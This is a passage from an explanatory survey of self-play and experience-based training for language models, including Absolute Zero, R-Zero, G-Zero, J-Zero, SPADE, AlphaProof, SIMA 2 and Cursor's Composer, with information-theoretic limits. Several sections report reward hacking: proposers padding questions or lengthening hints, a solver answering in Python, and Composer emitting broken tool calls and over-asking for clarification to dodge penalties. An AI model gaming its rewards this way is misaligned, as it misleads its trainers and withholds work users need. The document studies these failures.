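| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
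| Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Larger coder models gained more. The models had practised only on programs, but most of their improvement was in mathematics. The 7B coder model's average score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding.

Absolute Zero gained 15.2 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with six models that other groups had trained on human-curated coding problems, which gained only 0.65 points on average. The comparison is uneven, because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0 in mathematics. The other two started from the same coder model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero did.

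The trained 7B coder model also had the highest overall score among the 7B models compared. It beat the next best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points, even though that model had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general Qwen2.5 model, and when Absolute Zero started from the same model, it scored 1.8 points lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero. In coding, the coder model led its best rival by only 0.3 points. In mathematics, it scored 39.1, well below the 45.8 of a model trained on 484,000 human-curated examples. These results show that self-written problems can compete with thousands of human-curated ones, but not that they are generally better.

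The Llama result is a useful check because Qwen models can improve even when their rewards are unrelated to correctness. Llama gained 3.2 points with Absolute Zero and 4.5 with SimpleRL, which uses human-curated mathematics problems.

The researchers also removed parts of the system, using the general 7B model:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Proposer not trained, only prompted | 45.4 |
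| No earlier triplets shown to the proposer | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

Training the proposer added 1.4 points, less than showing it earlier problems or using all three types of task. Variety therefore seems to matter more than the reward for difficulty, at least in this model. A later analysis, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), found that the proposer wrote harder questions as training went on. The model's choices also became less varied, but this happened more slowly when the researchers left the proposer untrained.

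An independent attempt to reproduce Absolute Zero provides little evidence about whether the method works. Lucy Wingard, Gareth Tan and Lily Li had about five days for the attempt, which was their final project for a course. They used a 3B model and replaced general Python programs with one narrow family of problems in modular arithmetic. Accuracy on unseen problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 epochs. However, the proposer's reward stayed low until step 180 because the model could not format its problems correctly, and badly formatted proposals were replaced with problems prepared in advance. Most of the run therefore tested ordinary reinforcement learning on ready-made problems. When the model learned the format, its accuracy on unseen problems fell. Wingard suspects accuracy would have recovered in a longer run, but the team did not test this.

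### Practising without an answer key

R-Zero extends self-play to questions that no program can answer, as long as the solver's final answers can be compared. Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, Qwen3-8B's average score on general reasoning tests outside mathematics had risen by 3.81 points.

The labels became less reliable as the problems became harder. VentureBeat reports that 79% of the majority answers used as labels were correct in the first round and 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model. The solver could still improve if the errors were unrelated and largely cancelled out, as they did in the short majority-voting experiments described earlier. But a challenger that learns to write confusing questions could make the errors less random.

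Wei and colleagues compared R-Zero with Absolute Zero on newer models, using nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.8 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 24.7 | 35.5 | 34.9 |

The Absolute Zero figures come from another group's experiments, so one-point differences mean little. Both methods improved all three models, and R-Zero did about as well despite its unreliable labels.

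### Tasks with no single correct answer

A letter or a piece of advice has no final answer to check or put to a vote, so systems that write their own open-ended tasks need another source of reward.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one Llama model with 3 billion parameters as both challenger and solver. A separate reward model, already trained by others, scores the solver's answers. The solver is trained to raise its score, while the challenger is trained to write requests on which the solver scores badly. If the solver's answers average 0.8 on one request and 0.3 on another, the challenger learns to write more requests like the second.

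A low score can also mean that the request makes no sense. In some experiments, the game degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code obviously didn't help. The researchers therefore added a second score, based on the original model's rating of each request and answer on seven criteria, such as clarity and usefulness. Both players receive this score, so the challenger benefits from writing a clear request that the solver can answer well.

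GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original in 40.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. The original would win a third of comparisons with itself, since wins, ties and losses would be equally likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions reached 40.9%, and self-play without the second score reached 40.1%. Self-play thus roughly matched training on existing instructions, but all three methods depended on the same outside reward model.

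The challenger's requests became harder. One request after 500 steps was about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. One after 1,000 steps was for instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres with a single scuba tank, and one after 1,500 was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. Practising on the last two probably doesn't teach a model much about helping people.

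### Hints instead of a judge

*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward model. A proposer model writes a request and a hint, and a second model, the generator, answers the request once without the hint and once with it. Training makes the answer with the hint more likely and the other less likely. As in self-distillation, the generator learns to do without the hint, but here the hint also comes from a model.

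The proposer's reward is based on how much the hint changes the generator's view of its first answer:

δ = (1/T) Σ_t [ log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t) ]

Here q is the request, h is the hint, and a_t is the t-th of the T tokens in the answer written without the hint. If the hint makes each of these tokens about 5% less likely, δ is about 0.05. An obvious or irrelevant hint barely changes their probabilities, so δ stays near zero. The reward is meant to favour requests that are difficult for the generator and hints that add information it lacks.

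But the change that δ measures is not always an improvement. A persuasive wrong hint can also make the first answer look unlikely, and training would then favour a worse answer. The researchers prove that the method can approach the best possible model under idealised conditions, but the proof requires that answers with hints are usually better and that the requests cover a wide enough range.

The proposer can also inflate δ with long hints, so hints longer than 200 characters are penalized. The penalty for a 500-character hint is 0.09, more than the average δ in the training data. The researchers then train only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because they suspect that hints with a large effect give the answer away. This filter made little difference. After one round, Qwen3-8B averaged 34.96 with it and 34.65 without it, up from 33.95 before training.

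After two rounds, the average had risen to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama 3.1. These gains are small, and four of the seven scores in the average come from a single test of instruction following. The best sign that the method teaches something general is Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition problems, which rose from 7.19% to 12.40% even though over 70% of the training requests were for advice, writing or other tasks outside mathematics, coding and explanation.

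Huang and colleagues also trained the two models with R-Zero. It improved Qwen3-8B's mathematics more on both competition sets, but reduced both models' overall averages. On the strictest measure of instruction following, Qwen3-8B fell from 43.07% to 37.56%. When Chu and colleagues trained the same model with R-Zero, its score on that measure rose from 46.40% to 50.46%. The two groups trained and tested the model differently, which may explain the conflicting results, but the conflict makes claims about side effects uncertain.

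### Training the judge as well

J-Zero returns to a reward model, which its developers call the judge, and trains it alongside the challenger and solver. A fixed judge's ability limits what the solver can learn, but training the judge on its own scores could reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead create pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

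- The solver and the challenger both answer a task. The solver's answer counts as better, because training has rewarded it for answering well and the challenger only for writing difficult tasks.
- The challenger splits a task into smaller parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

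The judge gives each answer a score J, and training minimises

L = −log σ( J(better answer) − J(worse answer) )

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the judge scores the better answer 0.8 higher, it gives the correct ranking a probability of 69%, and training pushes this higher.

The rankings were not always correct. Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model, compared the answers and preferred the solver's to the challenger's in 87.9% of pairs at first and about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong. The combined answer began to win more than half the time in the fourth round, once the solver was good enough at the smaller parts, and later won 70–80% of the time.

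Both Qwen3 models improved over their starting scores. The first column of each pair covers tests with checkable answers, and the second covers open-ended requests:

| Method | 4B, checkable | 4B, open-ended | 8B, checkable | 8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 | 50.67 | 13.23 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 | 54.99 | 15.54 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 | 53.07 | 15.31 |
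| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 | 58.55 | 23.41 |

J-Zero's lead comes partly from starting with an existing 8B reward model as its judge, which R-Zero and G-Zero did not have. With this judge left unchanged, the 4B model still reached 52.72 on checkable tests and 16.37 on open-ended ones. Those scores include 7.81 of the 9.47 points gained on checkable tests and 6.79 of the 11.23 gained on open-ended ones. Training the judge added the rest, and mattered most after the third round, when the version with a fixed judge stopped improving.

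### Padding, repetition and early peaks

A proposer can earn its reward without writing useful problems. Wei and colleagues found that a proposer in unguided self-play could lengthen its questions with story text without adding new constraints. The pencil problem, for example, might gain a paragraph about the school and its headteacher but still require 12 × 8 ÷ 4. Absolute Zero gives no reward for trivial problems, but it still adds every valid problem to its memory, so the proposer may later receive trivial ones as examples.

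Repetition is another common failure. J-Zero, following R-Zero, groups problems by shared wording and penalizes those in larger groups more heavily, which catches near copies within one batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two kinds of repetition that this check misses. A challenger can repeat problems from earlier rounds, and it can test the same skill in different words. For example, a filter that compares wording may classify a problem about twelve boxes of pencils and one about twelve trays of eggs as different, even if both require exactly the same reasoning.

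Wei and colleagues' own system, DiagEvo, records why the solver fails in order to make practice more useful. A separate model compares a failed solution with one that reached the majority answer, identifies the first mistake in reasoning and stores its cause. The challenger then writes new problems that target the most frequent causes. DiagEvo also drops questions when the two most common answers are too close in frequency. If eight of sixteen answers are 24 and seven are 5, one changed answer could reverse the result. If the other eight answers were all different, 24 would have a clear lead with the same 50% agreement.

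On the same nine benchmarks, DiagEvo averaged 53.5 with Qwen3-4B, 5.6 points above R-Zero, and 57.4 with Qwen3-8B, 3.6 points above. Part of the gain may come from the separate model, which had already been post-trained and so brought in outside knowledge of what counts as a mistake.

Many self-play systems improve for a few rounds and then stop or get worse. Chu and colleagues found that R-Zero and G-Zero both peaked in the second round. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes the same pattern across such systems and attributes it to a lack of new information that the solver can learn. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), reports evidence that collapse is the normal outcome when a system fails to control what enters the training set or to tie the reward to something outside the model. *When Updating Stops Being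 Learning* (2026) cites experiments on code in which stopping early recovered part of the accuracy that models lost after their peak.

J-Zero improved through all ten rounds its developers ran, but the solver trained for only 15 steps per round, or 150 in total. In the majority-vote experiment that collapsed on a large problem set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps. The two set-ups differ too much to compare directly, but ten rounds are too few to show that training the judge prevents a later decline.

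## How does an agent collect training data by acting?

In most of the methods above, a model writes an answer and a verifier scores it. An agent is a model that works in steps. It runs a program or presses a key, sees the result, and then chooses its next action. The record of one attempt, called a trajectory, contains what the agent observed, what it did and how the attempt ended. David Silver and Richard Sutton call this kind of data "experience". Because an agent can run the programs it writes, its data can include their actual results and not only the model's claim that they work.

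### From a failing test to a weight update

Suppose a programmer's function for the pencil problem adds 12 and 8 instead of multiplying them. It returns 5, so a test that expects 24 fails. A coding agent might fix it like this:

1. The agent runs the test, and the computer replies "expected 24, got 5".
2. It opens the file and reads the code.
3. It replaces the plus sign with a multiplication sign.
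4. It runs the test again, sees it pass and reports that it has finished.

A separate program then runs further tests that the agent has not seen and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. The stored record consists of the request, the agent's actions, the computer's output and the reward.

The agent makes several attempts from the same starting point, and GRPO compares their rewards as it does for written solutions. If two of eight attempts succeed, dividing by the spread of the rewards turns the earlier advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.7 and −0.6. The update covers only the tokens the agent wrote and skips the computer's replies. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also limits each update so that one batch cannot change the model too much. Training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 28% or down once it has fallen by 20%.

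A single reward applies to the whole record of an attempt. If a successful attempt also opened three irrelevant files, training makes opening such files more likely too, unless failed attempts did so about as often.

Collecting these records takes more infrastructure than sampling text. One attempt may install a package while another finishes quickly, according to AI Engineer's summary of a talk about Composer, the software company Cursor's coding model. Cursor therefore has to balance the work to keep its machines busy. The practice environment must also closely resemble a user's computer, because a model can sometimes detect a fake environment, as Federico Cassano explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

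### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, an agent can act in an environment that doesn't simulate a user. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language. The agent receives the known facts and the goals still to prove. Its action is a tactic, a short command that changes them, and Lean carries out the tactic or rejects it. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so a five-step proof scores −5 and an eight-step proof scores −8. Lean checks every step, so the agent can't reach a right answer through wrong reasoning, as could happen with STaR.

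Few problems exist in Lean, so the researchers started with about 1 million problems in ordinary language. Experts translated roughly 2,500 by hand, and the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, on the translations. They then improved the model with a cycle like STaR's. The model translated problems that already had a correct Lean version, AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to that version, and the researchers added the translations that passed to the training data. The finished model turned the million problems into about 80 million Lean problems, many of them different translations of the same original.

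Only 60% of its translations of 50 Olympiad problems were correct, but AlphaProof can still learn from an incorrect one. If the pencil problem is mistranslated as a claim that each class gets 25 pencils, AlphaProof can disprove the claim, and Lean can confirm the disproof. A wrong translation only changes which statement the model practises on, so it doesn't reward a false answer as a wrong majority vote does.

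AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. In the main reinforcement learning stage, AlphaProof searched for proofs and disproofs, prioritizing problems that were new or that it solved only some of the time. It discarded failed attempts. Each training batch drew 10% of its examples from the human proofs and 90% from AlphaProof's own.

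During the search, the environment uses temporary placeholders for unfinished parts of a proof. A finished proof that still relied on one would be invalid, so the standard Lean program rechecks every proof from the beginning, and another command confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms.

The share of problems solved depends on how much computing each one gets, measured here in time on a TPU, Google's AI chip:

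| Average computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam university competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

In the last two rows, AlphaProof also trained on the problem it was trying to solve. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on them. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Lean checks AlphaProof's answers, whereas Zuo and colleagues' method of the same name uses a vote.

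At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, and left both combinatorics problems unsolved. Experts had first translated the problems into Lean, and Gemini had generated candidate answers for problems that required one. AlphaProof then needed two to three days for each solution.

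The method mainly required computing power, about 100,000 TPU-days for translation and another 80,000 for the main training stage. After training, the network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more steps. People supplied the original problems, the first translations, the library of proofs and Lean itself. Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a theorem is interesting, which Hubert and colleagues leave as an open question.

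### Worlds that a model writes

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean. In SPADE, a model writes its own environments as Python programs and then acts in them. Each program sets the starting state, defines what each action does and calculates the reward. In one simple game, the program picks a five-letter word, reports which letters of each guess are right and ends after six guesses. A SPADE game can run for 25 turns, whereas an Absolute Zero task ends with one answer, so the agent can practise gathering evidence before it commits to an answer.

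The model also writes a hint for each environment. As the designer, it earns

r = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

In one task about audio, the hint raised the agent's average from 0.30 to 0.65, so r was 0.35. If the agent always succeeds without help, or fails even with the hint, r is zero. In practice, r makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% favours environments that the agent wins 40% to 60% of the time, similar to R-Zero's preference for 50% agreement.

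Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on these games and tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and puzzles:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Without human documents | 53.5 |
| Without a memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Designer neither trained nor given a memory | 40.5 |

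A model trained on RLVE, a set of 400 human-engineered environments, also reached 53.0. SPADE's largest gains were on puzzles, while its scores on two mathematics competitions rose by only about one point. For each model in the table, the researchers picked the saved version with the highest average on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores. In a separate experiment, the model practised with simulated software tools instead of games, and its score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

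Each new game starts from one of 15,000 human documents on mathematics and science, which gives the designer a subject. Without these documents, the designer at one point produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. People also wrote the designer's detailed instructions, the list of six skills to practise, the validity checks and the learning rule.

The games need little human labour but many attempts. The agent makes 16 attempts at each of 24 environments in each of 400 rounds, for a total of 153,600. Measuring the effect of the hints adds about 38,400 more. The games' rewards are less reliable than Lean's, because the validity check only confirms that a program runs without crashing. A game with a mistake in its answer could pass, and the agent would then learn the mistake.

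A Python game consists of text, but *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) trained an agent to play three-dimensional video games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Without game training, the underlying Gemini model could describe a game but succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks. Most of the training data therefore came from people. In some sessions, one person gave instructions while another carried them out.

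The agent then practised without further demonstrations in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that was not in its training data. One Gemini model set it tasks, such as gathering berries, and another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match human preferences.

The agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of experienced human players. The scorer that measured this progress also supplied the reward, so a separate trial gives better evidence. In that trial, researchers guided an agent trained on Gemini's tasks through the game, and the agent built a shelter within an hour. The original agent made much less progress.

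The team also had the agent practise in interactive, photorealistic scenes generated by the model Genie 3. Practice in city scenes improved the agent's scores on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. Genie 3 offers far more variety than a set of licensed games, but a generated scene has no built-in record of success, so the reward again depended on Gemini's assessment of a video.

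Learning to play reduced some of the model's other abilities. Before the practice in *ASKA*, it scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on AIME mathematics problems and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions, in relative terms. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, but it seems larger than that.

### Learning from users

Simulated environments leave out the person who asked for the work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects experience from its customers instead. Composer edits users' code, and the editor records how they respond, such as by keeping an edit or sending a complaint. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates Composer's weights, tests the new version for obvious problems and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data comes from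 the current model or one very close to it.

A user's reaction can be a crude signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* gives an open-source example for code completion. If the user presses Tab to take a suggestion, the program records an acceptance. If they do something else or wait ten seconds, it records a rejection, even if they only looked away from the screen.

Cursor first used this kind of training for Tab, its code-completion model. It reports that the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

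For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, without error ranges. The feedback is so noisy that training requires very large batches, and each update could give customers a worse model. Longer tasks will make feedback rarer, but they expect it to be clearer because users will judge a finished result.

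The model generates only its own side of each record. Cursor's customers supply the tasks and the judgements of quality, often just by doing their normal work. Cursor's engineers built the recording software, the rules that turn reactions into rewards, and the tests run before release.

### How a scoring flaw becomes training data

Flaws in two of Cursor's reward rules changed Composer's behaviour. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a set format. The training program originally discarded any attempt with an invalid call, so those attempts received no negative reward. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

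Such a habit can grow even if it never earns a reward. Suppose that on a hard task 2% of attempts succeed, 78% fail and 20% contain a broken call. If a round of training doubles the weight of the successes, halves that of the failures and ignores the broken calls, the relative weights become 4, 39 and 20. Broken calls now make up 32% of attempts, because failures have become rarer. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures, which in this example would reduce their weight to 10 and their share to 19%.

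The other flaw was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so a bad edit could lower its score but a question to the user could not. Composer learned to ask for clarification instead of making risky edits. Training on those records made such questions more common, so they took up more of the next batch. Without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less. Filtering out low-scoring attempts cannot remove this kind of behaviour, because the faulty rule does not give it a low score. Some shortcuts may also encourage other misconduct.

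Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where it just shows up as a higher score. That is plausible when the cheating produces broken work that users notice. But Cursor found Composer's excessive questions by monitoring how often it edited code, which a developer can also do in a simulation.

### Weights and memory

An agent can also learn without any change to its weights. After fixing the pencil function, it could save the note "run the tests from the main folder". If the software puts that note into the agent's prompt the next day, the agent can avoid repeating a mistake. Developers can remove the lesson by deleting the note. A weight update affects the agent's behaviour without any note in the prompt, but developers cannot simply find and delete a single lesson from the weights.

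SPADE updates its model's weights and also keeps a memory of up to 200 past environments. For each one, the memory records the skill it tests and how much the hint helped. The designer reads some of the most useful examples before it writes new environments, and the oldest records drop out when the memory is full. Removing the memory lowered the final average from 58.3 to 53.2 even though training still updated the weights, so the memory improved the data that the model learned from.

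The SIMA 2 agent must respond quickly, so it can keep only a short stretch of recent play in its context. Practice in *ASKA* changed its weights, so it kept the skills after the recordings had left its context. For longer tasks, the SIMA Team paired it with a larger Gemini model that wrote a summary of events and reread it at the next step. The summary let the system keep track of the current task without training either model.

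Memory is quicker to update and easier to inspect than a model's weights, but it helps only when the software retrieves the right record and the model uses it well. A false or malicious note can also mislead the agent every time it is retrieved. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a designer that learned only through memory could match one whose weights also change.

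## Where can new information come from?

An agent can learn from a customer's complaint or the output of a program. R-Zero uses neither, because its questions and labels all come from the model's own weights. This raises an objection from information theory, because a model that receives no outside information seemingly can't learn anything it did not already know.

### What the objection rules out

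The objection rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write as

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here W is something about the world, X is the data people collected about it, and Y is anything a person or program makes from X alone. I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Y cannot reveal more about W than X does, however someone processes X.

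For example, suppose one of four equally likely schools bought the pencils in the pencil problem, and the training text gives no clue which. The model can write a million stories about the purchase and train on the most common answer, but its chance of naming the right school stays at one in four. Improving those odds requires a source outside the loop, such as an invoice.

The limit applies only to what comes from X alone. When a coding agent runs a command on a real server, or a customer rejects its edit, the outcome does not follow from the old training data, so it can carry new information.

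The objection fails for mathematics for a different reason. In Shannon's information theory, a result carries information only if it was uncertain. The answer to 12 × 8 ÷ 4 is certain to be 24, so it carries none, and by the same measure even the proof of a famous conjecture adds zero bits. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Its weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. Standard measures seem to imply that it learned very little, because the rules and the training procedure fit in a short program. But these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out everything about chess from the rules and would learn nothing more from practice.

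### Problems that are easy to make and hard to solve

Real models have limited computing power, so some problems are much easier for them to make than to solve. Multiplying the primes 53 and 61 gives 3,233 in one step, but finding the factors of 3,233 by trying each prime in turn takes sixteen divisions. A laptop can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in an instant, but no known method lets ordinary computers factor the product in a reasonable time.

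A proposer can pick two primes, multiply them and show the solver only the product. The problem has a known answer, even if the proposer could not have found it by factoring. Absolute Zero's abduction tasks work the same way. Python runs a program to get an output, and the solver has to find an input that produces it. Practice on such problems can teach the solver a new method without any outside data.

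In Shannon's theory, the direction makes no difference. Predicting X and then Y takes as many bits as predicting Y and then X:

H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

Finzi and colleagues prove that the two sides can differ for an observer with limited computing power. If X is a random string of n bits and Y is the output of a function of X that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, the backward order takes more bits, and the gap grows faster than log n. The proof assumes that such one-way functions exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

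The researchers also trained models on online chess games written in two orders, with the moves either before or after the final position. A model can get the final position by carrying out the moves, but to get the moves from the position, it has to work out how the game could have reached it. With enough computing power, models trained with the position first predicted the data less well but learned more structure from it than models trained with the moves first. This difference disappeared when there was little computing power.

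### Learnable information

A problem can also be too hard to teach anything. If a solver has no hope of factoring a 600-digit number, the correct factors look like random digits to it. Finzi and colleagues therefore separate the structure that a limited observer can learn from what still looks random to it. They look for the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

among all programs that run within a time limit T. The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for epistemic complexity, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy.

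The sequence 010101… has little entropy or epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. A million coin flips also have low epiplexity, since no program can do better than guessing, but their entropy is a million bits.

In one experiment, researchers generated data with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly and had little left to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because the result looked random. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so the amount of synthetic data is a poor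 indicator of how much a model can learn from it.

Nobody can search through every possible program, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training a neural network. For each piece of data, they compare how badly the network predicted it at first sight with how badly the fully trained network predicts it, and add up the differences:

epiplexity ≈ Σ_i [ log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i) ]

Here Z_i is the i-th piece of data, P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. If the predictions of P_i are on average half a bit per token worse than those of P_M over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. This estimate is rough and typically several times larger than the result of a slower, more rigorous method. It measures how much structure a model has learned but not whether that structure is useful, so a model that has learned rule 54 may be no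 better at dividing pencils among classes.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a 2026 position paper by Wei Liu, Siya Qi, Yali Du and Yulan He, applies this measure to self-play. Liu and colleagues call epiplexity a proxy for "learnable information". They argue that a loop can keep improving a model only if each round produces more learnable information, which requires problems with structure that the solver has not yet learned but can learn.

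### When a model judges better than it generates

Proposing hard problems does not help unless something can recognise a good answer. A model can do this itself if it judges answers better than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

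Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the model approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it keeps 40 correct and 20 wrong, so 67% of the kept answers are correct, a gap of 17 points over the unfiltered answers. Training on the kept answers can raise the model's accuracy to about 67%. But if the model judges the same answers the same way in the next round, it will approve everything that is left, so the gap will be zero even though a third of the answers are still wrong.

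Real models behaved much like this. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K school word problems, using each model's own judgements. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in the largest model as in the smallest. Part of the two smaller models' improvement in the first round came from learning the required answer format.

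The gap also depends on the task. The researchers tested Qwen-2 models on factual questions and on small Sudoku puzzles:

| Model size | Factual questions, accuracy | Factual questions, gap | Sudoku, accuracy | Sudoku, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

With factual questions, a model that does not know the answer usually cannot recognise it either, as one would expect from the data-processing inequality. On Sudoku, only the largest models benefited from self-improvement, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues suggest that models have seen many checks of mathematical solutions in their pretraining data but few of Sudoku grids, so smaller models may lack the reasoning ability to check them.

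Better judging can increase the gap. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's size and shrank as the model writing the answers got larger, because its mistakes became harder to spot. Combining checking methods also increased the gap. Qwen-2 72B had a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three methods alone, and 3.7 points when it kept only answers that passed all three.

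### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) accepts that self-training cannot create information not already in the model, but argues that it makes "hidden knowledge" easier to use. The paper calls this sharpening, which means training a model to give the answers that the model itself rates most highly.

The simplest rating is the probability that the model assigns to a complete answer. Because a model writes one token at a time, it may not give its most probable answer. Suppose it starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 20%. After B, it always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces an answer that starts with A, even though the most probable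 complete answer starts with B.

To find better answers, the researchers drew 50 answers from a model and kept the one with the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than choosing the most likely token at each step. They then trained some of the models on the selected answers, which improved performance without the need to draw 50 answers each time.

Sharpening by filtering works only if good answers turn up among the samples. If one in a thousand answers is good, 50 samples have about a 5% chance of including one. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can sometimes get around this limit by deliberately exploring unusual answers. With either method, the most highly rated answers must also tend to be correct. Otherwise, sharpening makes a common mistake more frequent, as a majority vote can.

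### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than sharpen a model, even when a verifier has the right answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning before and after such training. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

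The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

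A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves the first problem on 30% of its attempts and the second on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

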